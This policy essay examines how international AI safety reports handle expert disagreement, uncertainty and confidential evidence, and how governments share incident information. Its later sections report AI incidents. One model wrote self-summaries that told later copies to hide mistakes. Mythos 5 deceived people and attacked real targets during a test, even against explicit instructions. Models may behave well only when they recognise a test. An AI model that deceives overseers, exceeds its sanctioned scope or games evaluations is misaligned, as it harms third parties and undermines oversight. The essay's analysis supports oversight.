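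Some experts would refuse to give a probability at all. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that forecasters have neither a record of similar events to extrapolate from nor an accepted theory to calculate with. On this view, a survey makes guesses look more reliable than they are. The objection is strong for events without precedent, but a government that must decide whether to spend money on such a risk is still assuming some probability, even if nobody writes it down.

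### The rules on disagreement

The 2024 rules for Bengio's report gave government nominees the option of having their dissent printed, but did not give that option to the scientists who wrote the report or to its senior advisers, including Narayanan. Ireland's complaint about tone appeared in the 2024 interim edition on a page headed "Differing views". The 2026 edition has no separate page for differing views.

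Another rule that the UK government published, which may be more useful to readers, told the writers to acknowledge "where and why" the wider expert community disagrees. The interim edition's summary explained that experts often differ about large-scale risks because they disagree about what steps society will take to limit them, or how well those steps will work. They also disagree about how fast AI will advance. This explanation should change how a minister reads a low estimate of risk, because an estimate that assumes governments will prevent a disaster is not a reason for them to do less.

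The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes its mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements", but its preliminary report records no disagreements among its own 40 members. According to the report's disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and the members' agreement is "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous").

Ressa described the report differently at its launch, telling the UN briefing that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and the minimum on which all the members agreed. In the same opening statement she said that scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. In the invented example, the floor is 1% and the centre, the median, is 10%, and a "broad consensus" that left out a few members could give a different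 figure. A government therefore cannot tell whether a finding in the UN report is the least that any member believes or roughly what a typical member believes.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of playing down disagreement. They argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions should be expected to disagree, and that an independent panel is valuable because it can make disputes visible. They want the Panel to publish a threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority positions. Where members disagree, the Panel should set out each view and the basis for it, in words that show how strong the evidence is.

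The criticism seems right about disagreements among the members, though the Panel does report disputes in the published research. It lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as whether AI's help with individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies. The Panel also had only about six weeks to write, and agreeing on a method for recording dissent takes time.

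The IPCC did not start with such a method either. Târziu (2024) reports in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* that the IPCC's parent organisations did not specify what kind of assessment it should perform. Its leaders at first borrowed procedures from the World Meteorological Organization when in doubt, and had their own rules by March 1991, more than two years after the IPCC was founded. The UN Panel has a yearly deadline and can hardly wait that long, but nothing in its mandate stops it from adopting a rule on dissent before its next report.

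In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, the Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a council of 40 states for the UN Panel. They suggested that the scientists' draft of the annual report should stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 governments, voted to change it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, and the council would approve the whole report by the same two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Unlike in the IPCC's line-by-line approval of its summary, no single government could block a finding.

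Twenty-seven governments could still remove a finding that every scientist accepted. A government's footnote shows readers what that government dislikes, which may have little to do with the evidence. A more promising part of the proposal is a norm that the scientists include "all credible positions" in the report. Morse and colleagues point out that this would make it easier to agree on a single text and would show readers how uncertain the subject is. The scientists would have to decide which positions are credible, and a majority could use that power to exclude a view it finds embarrassing. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion would make this harder.

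### Four descriptions of losing control

Experts disagree about loss of control more than any other subject in these reports. The term refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio's three reports and the UN Panel's report each describe the dispute differently.

The summary of the interim edition, which the UK government published in May 2024, listed loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks that could emerge. It said that researchers debated how likely these scenarios were, but it did not describe the positions in that debate.

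The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described three views among experts on loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the consequences could be so severe. The report also recorded a broad consensus among them that the AI of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. A few months later, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, quoted both the agreement and the three-way split, so at least in this case new readers received the description of the dispute as well as the consensus.

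In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reduced the three groups to two. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, and others think they are "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of their potential severity. The second group could include both an expert who puts the chance at 2% and one who puts it at 60%. In the invented example, this wording would group the experts at 10% with those at 40%, but a government with a threshold of 12% would need to tell them apart.

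The 2026 edition explains the dispute better than its predecessors did. It traces it to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. It also gives the sceptics' reasons. Some think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A government could use this to decide which research to fund, since a good test of monitoring would provide evidence for or against one of the sceptics' arguments.

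Neither edition estimates how many experts are in each group. "Some experts" could mean a handful or nearly half of the field.

The UN Panel does not mention any split over likelihood. It says that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage this adequately. Experts with very different estimates of the risk could endorse that statement. A risk that rises from 0.01% to 0.1% has grown significantly, and so has one that rises from 5% to 40%. By agreeing that the risk grows, the Panel's members may have avoided a much harder argument about how large it is.

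Bengio led or jointly led the work on all four reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, while acknowledging that opinions on the probability vary. The second group in the 2026 report gives essentially the same reason for concern. This overlap doesn't make the report's wording unfair, but sceptical readers would have more confidence in it if sceptics had confirmed that it described them accurately.

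Two prominent sceptics worked on the 2026 report, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan again as a senior adviser. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, was also a senior adviser. In late 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20%. The report deserves credit for involving people who disagree so widely. But it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so readers cannot infer from the list of names that Kapoor or Hinton accepts the passage on loss of control. Including a signed page from each side would have been more informative.

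Points of agreement can also go out of date. The 2026 report says that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but it considered evidence only up to December 2025. The Hugging Face breach happened the following summer. It fell well short of loss of control as the report defines it, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, but some of the experts behind the report's statement might now want to qualify it.

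### Elections without countries

A panel can also avoid a dispute by being vague about the facts. The UN Panel's report has a box on AI and elections that mentions AI-cloned voices of "a sitting Head of State" in calls urging people not to vote in a primary, without saying that the voice was President Biden's and the primary was in New Hampshire. It also describes a presidential election in which test accounts on a platform reportedly saw content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputed this. The main text then says that a presidential election was annulled because of digital interference for the first time in history. Only a footnote names the country, Romania, and it makes the narrower claim that the decision was the first of its kind in Europe.

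The box describes the Romanian case as still in legal dispute and the platform's role as one of several contested factors. It then says that some experts associate recent examples with AI-enabled interference and others contest this, but it does not say which examples they contest. The calls in New Hampshire are surely less disputed than the Romanian case, where the argument was largely about how a platform's algorithm promoted a candidate. But a reader who knew neither case would think they were equally doubtful.

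Leaving out the countries' names may have helped members from 37 countries to agree, and it makes the box less likely to offend a delegation, but it also makes the claims harder to check. An election official in another country who wanted to know what the Romanian court found, and on what evidence, would have to start from a footnote. The Panel could have named the countries and set out what each side says without recommending anything.

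### Forecasts and scenarios

In the 2024 interim edition, Bengio's team reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. For the 2026 edition, the team tried to be more precise about the future. It worked with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030, and with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, on numerical forecasts.

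The report describes four scenarios for AI progress. It calls all four plausible and says experts have little consensus on which is most likely. In the first, progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960, and AI still needs detailed instructions and checking. In the second, progress slows, and AI systems become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at its recent rate, and AI systems can do many professional tasks that take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

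The four scenarios help officials imagine futures they might otherwise ignore and look for policies that would work in several of them. But they don't include probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of research on catastrophic AI risks. Without probabilities, governments struggle to compare scenarios, set thresholds or decide which precautions to pay for first, and the uncertainty stays implicit in the narrative. A finance ministry that gave the four scenarios equal attention would in effect be forecasting that they are equally likely, which none of the experts had done.

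The numerical forecasts are easier to use. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would soon speed up enough to make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. In the invented example above, the government would act on the first figure but not the second. Bengio and colleagues report both without averaging them. They add that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI was outperforming human researchers on month-long projects. That condition gives a government a specific development to watch for, which a single average would not.

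Readers can also find out when a numerical forecast is wrong, which is harder with a statement that progress "may be rapid". In another study, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would solve 75% of a set of undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. The UN Panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath had already reached 88% in 2026. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, and one miss does not discredit the forecasters, but it suggests that they were too cautious about mathematics. An official could take that into account when reading their other predictions.

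The UN Panel did something similar for the economy. It reports forecasts of AI's effect that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a full-automation scenario in which output grows roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for annual US productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2%, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly. But the main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote describes it as total productivity growth. These are very different claims, because productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI.

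The same footnote contains one of the most useful findings in the report. An analysis of the survey answers found that the vast majority of the disagreement remained even when experts assumed the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb the technology. This is in tension with what Bengio told reporters at the report's launch, that economists who disagree typically expect AI to develop differently. A government that wants to settle the dispute should therefore fund better data on jobs before better forecasts of AI. Printing only the median would have hidden this finding, and the Panel came close to hiding it by leaving it in a footnote.

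### Putting probabilities into words

The IPCC has the best-known system for expressing uncertainty. Its authors choose from a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

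A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. An author can therefore say that an event is unlikely and also that the evidence for this is poor. This is more precise than ordinary prose. For example, the UN Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which would be true whether the chance were 1% or 40%.

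Fixed terms work less well when experts disagree widely. On the IPCC's scale, the three groups in the invented example would call the disaster "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "about as likely as not". If the panel used the mean of 15.25%, it would write "unlikely", but that term also covers 5% and 30%, so a government with a threshold of 12% would still not know whether to act.

Readers also misunderstand terms such as "very likely". In a 2009 study in *Psychological Science*, the psychologist David Budescu, with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the authors had meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could look up the official definitions, and others saw the numbers printed next to the words. People tended to choose figures much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely"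 to mean less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Access to the definitions did not solve the problem. The volunteers' answers also varied with their views on climate change.

In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The pattern was similar everywhere. Printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought people's answers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart, but many answers still fell outside the official range.

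The participants were members of the public, and a government scientist who uses the scale every week would probably do better. But ministers and journalists read these reports too, and the UN Panel writes for governments working in many languages. The experiments suggest that both AI assessments could easily be improved by printing a number beside the word wherever the evidence supports one. They also suggest that a table of definitions at the front of a report is unlikely to help much.

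### The ice that the IPCC left out

The IPCC's 2007 report shows how scientists can agree on a number by leaving out the part they cannot agree on. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of this century, but this range excluded the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster. Scientists had recently seen glaciers there speed up, but their models could not reproduce this, and they had no agreed way to estimate how much it might add to the rise.

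The summary for policymakers stated that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, that larger values were possible, and that scientists understood too little to give an upper limit. But the figures reached more people than the caveat. The IPCC's previous report, in 2001, had calculated its range differently, and scientists had since become more worried about the ice. A reader who compared only the numbers could still conclude that the worst case had become less serious, because the 2001 range was 9 to 88 centimetres.

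Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science* in 2007. They argued that the search for consensus had focused attention on expected outcomes, and that policymakers also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out or play down. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible, and several of the report's authors replied that it had discussed these uncertainties openly. Both sides had a point. A planner designing a sea wall needs the upper end of the range more than the middle, and although the report included that information, its authors had put it where many readers would miss it.

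In 2013 the IPCC began including an estimate for rapid ice loss, and the top of its likely range for 2100 rose to 98 centimetres. In 2021 it added a separate line to its main chart of sea levels, showing a rise approaching two metres by 2100. The IPCC had low confidence in this rise but could not rule it out if emissions were very high. Drawing it as a separate line let readers see the disputed projection alongside the agreed range without confusing the two.

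### A clear message or a full account

The case for a clear common message is serious. A ministry with one official working on AI has no time to weigh three schools of thought on every risk. Governments that oppose action can exploit published disagreement, as tobacco companies did for decades when they exaggerated scientists' doubts about whether smoking caused cancer. When a report sets rival positions side by side, readers also tend to overestimate the weaker one. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this in 2016 by telling people how many economists on an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from an economist on each side. Those participants were worse than the others at distinguishing the questions on which economists largely agreed from those that divided them, even though they had seen the numbers.

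These arguments are probably decisive for a minor risk, where a panel can print only the median, but they are much weaker for a severe one. In the invented example, the ten experts at 40% account for 10 of the 15.25 percentage points in the mean, or about two-thirds of the expected loss. A panel that prints only what everybody accepts leaves out most of the expected loss the government would be trying to prevent. It also lets its most sceptical member set the figure, since one expert who said 0.01% would lower the agreed minimum a hundredfold.

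If a panel always printed its highest estimate, anyone who wanted attention could name a higher one. A panel should include a minority position only if its proponents explain how the harm would come about and what evidence would show that the explanation was wrong. The fear of faster ice loss met this standard in 2007, because scientists had already measured glaciers speeding up. Some arguments about loss of control also meet it, such as the concern that models which recognise tests will hide dangerous abilities. Bare assertions that advanced AI will inevitably kill everyone, or that it never could, do not meet it.

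The UN Panel could try a fuller account with little extra work before its next report in May 2027. Its 40 members could each estimate a few severe risks independently, then estimate them again after a discussion. The report would open with the points all members accepted, then show the range and spread of their estimates, with a short argument from each main group. Members who share Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about such numbers could decline to give one, and the report would include a count of those who declined. The answers would need to be anonymous, since some members work for AI companies and others live under governments that might resent a frank estimate.

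Publishing members' estimates might embarrass the Panel by showing that its members disagree more than "broad consensus" suggests. Governments that dislike regulation would quote the lowest estimates, and those that favour it would quote the highest. But governments can already quote experts who publicly take either position, without knowing how many Panel members agree with them. If the estimates were close together, they would be much better evidence of consensus than a disclaimer.

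## Evidence that a public report cannot contain

A panel can record its members' disagreements only about evidence they have seen. Pouget and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Bengio's first report relied on published sources and had no mechanism for using classified or proprietary data. Companies have since reviewed drafts in the series, and Bengio and colleagues thank Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, among others, for reviewing the 2026 edition. But a reviewer can correct a mistake in a draft without revealing the test results that contradict it.

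### What only the developers know

Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so companies make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

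Some evidence exists only because a company looked for it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes reports on six incidents that OpenAI published in September 2026. In one, copies of its GPT-5.6 Sol model wrote summaries of their work for their own later use and included instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI detected this behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training that model, and in 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Outside scientists could not have calculated either figure, and they cannot tell whether the detected rate fell because the newer model behaves better or because the monitoring catches less.

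Companies can also miss things in their own records. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had begun hacking real organisations on three occasions during tests. Anthropic later counted four. To look for more, it had its model Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no others as severe. Forty part-time panel members could not review that many transcripts, even if the company gave them every file.

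There are good reasons to withhold some of this material. Publishing it could help attackers, and evaluators keep test questions private because a model that has seen the answers in training will score well without having the ability being tested. Other reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or a lawsuit, are less respectable. A government that receives only a company's summary usually cannot tell whether something was left out for a good reason.

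### Two months to publish, a year between editions

Even published evidence takes time to reach a minister through an assessment. Both current reports were about two months out of date when published, judging by the latest evidence they use.

| Report | Latest evidence | Published | Age of evidence in early December 2026 | Important later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | December 2025 | February 2026 | About 12 months | The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, the US directive in June, the Hugging Face breach |
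| UN Panel's preliminary report | April to May 2026 | July 2026 | About 7 months | The US directive in June, the Hugging Face breach, the UK test of Mythos 5 in July |

In the UN report, the Panel predicted that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". By the time the report came out on 1 July, the US government had already restricted access to two such models and lifted the restriction.

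Updating a yearly report more often would help more than shortening the two months of editing. At the doubling rates that the UN Panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete grows by 22 to 41% in two months, but at least doubles in seven months and may more than triple ($2^{7/4} \approx 3.4$). The UN Panel's thematic briefs provide more frequent updates, but their writers still depend on what companies and public bodies have disclosed.

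### What companies must tell governments

Two laws now require developers to report some information they might prefer to keep private. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

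The deadlines in days for these developers come from a code of practice that the European Commission released in July 2025, not from the Act itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Developers that have not signed it still have a legal duty to report. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, setting out the risks they assessed and the precautions they took. The Office may therefore know about a model's dangers before any scientific panel does.

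California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the law as enacted, developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

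| Rule | What has happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
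| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

A first report under the EU code may contain little more than the basic facts. Updates follow every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must include the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. They are much closer than a press release to what a foreign government would want.

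The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. One of OpenAI's six incidents took place on 18 July 2026, and the company discovered it on 9 August. If it had been reportable within 15 days of discovery, a regulator might not have heard of it until 24 August, 37 days after the event. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, recounts the European Commission's warning that signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten, so developers need to keep records before anything goes wrong. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report.

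Both laws cover near misses poorly. If a technician stops a model from attacking a hospital, nobody has suffered the harm that most of the definitions require. Near misses are often the most useful incidents to share, because they reveal a danger while there is still time to prevent the damage. For this reason, airlines and aviation regulators have collected reports of them for decades.

### Who may see what the EU knows

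Information that a developer gives the AI Office does not automatically reach anyone else. Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Article 55 applies this protection to information from developers of the most powerful models. Companies may claim the protection too broadly, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that claims of trade secrecy make the Act harder to enforce.

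The article does allow the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU, if the exchange is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the country concerned that guarantees an adequate level of protection.

This wording fits some potential partners poorly. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department and does not regulate anyone, so its status as a regulatory authority is doubtful. The UN Panel is certainly not a regulatory authority, and it does not belong to a third country. Article 78 does not mention international organisations, whereas the EU's data protection law repeatedly refers to "third countries and international organisations" together, so EU legislators know how to include both.

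Despite the omission, AI Office officials could still give the UN information that is not confidential, such as the number of incidents of each type, as long as nobody could work out a company's secrets from it. A company could also agree to the release of its own information. Article 78 does not affect the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. But it gives the Office no clear way to send the UN Panel a confidential test result.

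These provisions date from the Act's adoption in 2024. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, its targeted amendments include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and various simplifications. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. This may give the Office more evidence, which would make the limits on what it may pass on more important.

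California's rules also provide for sharing incident reports only within the United States. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. From 2027 the Office must publish a yearly summary in anonymous and aggregated form. Foreign governments will be able to read that summary, but they would have to get the details of a particular incident from the US federal government, the company or the press.

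### How the UK institute published an awkward finding

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had no comparable law to follow in July 2026, when one of its tests went wrong. It was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see their full abilities. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

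The institute stopped the tests within an hour of its security team's alert. It published a summary and a 35-page technical report within a week, but did not give everyone the same information.

| Who | What they received | When |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, the platform hosting the project | Notice of the agents' activity, and help with removing what they had left behind | Before the public |
| The public | A summary and a technical report on the incident | Within a week |
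| A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic | The full transcripts | During the investigation |
| A larger group at both organisations | Transcripts without sensitive details | During the investigation |
| The public | An analysis of why the model behaved as it did | 23 October |
| METR | Transcripts and access for its own review | Under way by October |

The first account, UK AISI's *Incident Report*, was unusually frank. In it, the institute admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also set up some runs wrongly, which gave the agents reason to think the task could not be done legitimately. The summary mentions telling GitHub, its affected users and other affected parties, but does not mention telling any foreign government.

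It also gives the number of tests, which companies often leave out. The institute ran the exercise 122 times, 43 of them with Mythos 5, and found actions outside the rules in 10 runs, nine with Mythos 5 and one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Somebody who read three randomly chosen Mythos runs would have had a 48% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that could choose which runs to show a government could have shown 34 clean ones without falsifying anything. Readers can therefore learn little from a test result unless they know how many times the test was run and who selected the examples.

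The October analysis was more awkward for Anthropic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the rules. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

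Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. That result suggests the problem is largely confined to one model, but the institute found that six of the seven models it tested often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people. Both results can be right because the experiments differed, but a government that saw only one of them could easily misjudge how widespread the problem is.

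The newest models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the models more often recognised they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this recognition might partly explain the improvement in Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A public account from either organisation alone might have omitted the disagreement.

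The institute could lose access by publishing such findings, since it has that access only through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about a month after the first account, bypassing the institute for the first time, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. No public evidence connects the two events. The company cooperated closely on the October analysis, which includes results for Mythos 5.1, so the institute did study that model after its release. The head of a smaller institute might still hesitate to criticise a company whose next model the institute hoped to test.

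The case shows that a government body can publish a lot about a dangerous event without giving attackers useful help. It could describe what the model did, how often, and what the testers had done wrong, while withholding the transcripts and the names of the people involved. The basic facts took a week to come out, and the explanation took 87 days. A panel that waited for the explanation would have missed the period when other testers most needed to check their own systems.

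### The military exclusion

The UN Panel cannot cover some subjects, however freely companies and governments publish information about them. The General Assembly resolution that created the Panel limits its activities to "the non-military domain", so it leaves out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that this concerns the military domain.

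The Panel can therefore assess whether AI might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, but not whether AI might help a state's weapons programme. It lists the terrorist case among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It reports that studies show AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and use dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

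Separating private from military users makes diplomatic sense, because few governments would let a UN body examine their armed forces, but it makes much less scientific sense. A model that can explain a difficult laboratory step to a terrorist can also explain it to a government scientist, and the same test would detect the capability in both cases. The Panel could report such a test if it concerned private groups, but could not discuss what an army with trained staff and proper laboratories might do with the same help. Many governments may worry more about a hostile neighbour with these advantages than about private groups.

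Other international bodies fill the gap better for chemical weapons than for biological ones. States that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention accept inspections by a permanent organisation in The Hague, which also has scientific advisers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The exclusion therefore matters most for biological weapons, where evidence about state programmes comes mainly from intelligence agencies and governments have the fewest ways to check it.

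### A summary that other governments could trust

The case for openness is strongest when the people who learn of a danger can do something about it. If testers find that a model exploits a flaw in a particular program, the program's makers can fix it. Security researchers commonly give them about 90 days before publishing the details. Secrecy is useful during that period, but afterwards it mostly protects those who failed to fix the problem. A method for making a virus more dangerous is different, because nobody can protect the world's population against it in 90 days. A public report should say that such a method exists only if the warning is worth the risk of prompting someone to look for it, and should never include the method.

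Secrecy also creates security risks, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes they cannot see and governments cannot prepare for dangers they do not know about.

Summaries of secret evidence have badly misled governments before. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and cited four human sources. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the main source had invented the story, and that American intelligence officers had identified another as a fabricator before the speech. Powell's audience had no way to question the sources or discover how weak they were, and citing four of them made the claim sound much better supported than it was.

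A trustworthy summary of secret AI evidence would let readers judge the quality of the evidence without seeing all of it. Suppose a government announced that, in tests with the safeguards switched off, 12 of 40 untrained volunteers completed a dangerous planning task with the help of a new model. Readers would also need to know how volunteers did with existing tools. If 4 of 40 succeeded with a search engine and 9 of 40 with a model that anyone can download, the new model adds only 7.5 percentage points to what is already available. Withdrawing it would achieve much less than readers would expect from the first result alone. Publishing these figures would not reveal how to do the task.

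The summary should also state the model version, the date, the safeguards in place and who chose the examples. It should say what the government is withholding and whether the reason is security or a company's commercial interest. Readers could then challenge a claim of commercial secrecy without asking for information that would help someone build a weapon. A date for reviewing the secrecy would also help, since details of a flaw may be dangerous today but harmless once defenders have fixed it.

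How much assurance a public report provides depends largely on who else has read the full evidence. A reader from a government with different interests would provide the most assurance, especially if that reader could publish a disagreement. The UK institute gave the Mythos transcripts to the model's developer, which had reason to contest harsh conclusions, and to METR, a third party. A tester from a sceptical government would have made the findings more persuasive abroad.

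A government could reasonably rely on a good summary to warn its hospitals or delay its own use of a model for a few weeks, because these steps do little harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. But it should insist that an expert of its own choosing read the underlying evidence, under a secrecy agreement, before it bans a model for years or accuses another state of an attack.

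## How governments exchange AI safety information now

No established international channel lets a government send its own expert to read another government's evidence on AI. Governments now mostly exchange advice on how to test models, and reports in which companies describe their own precautions. In autumn 2026 some governments also promised to warn each other about serious incidents, but as of early December there is no public sign that any of these alert systems is running.

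### The network of AI safety institutes

The broadest of these channels grew out of the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says their cooperation may include sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. The signatories qualified this list with "may" and "where appropriate", and it does not oblige any of them to share test results. They also intended to use the International AI Safety Report to guide and align their policies. The United States signed the statement under Joe Biden, less than two years before it declined to back the report's 2026 edition.

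The institutes launched their network in San Francisco that November. It now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed. China and India are not members, and neither is any country in Latin America.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting. CAISI's parent agency, the US standards agency NIST (2026),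 said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. CAISI can do that and still share testing methods, but other members should probably not count on it to volunteer awkward findings about American models.

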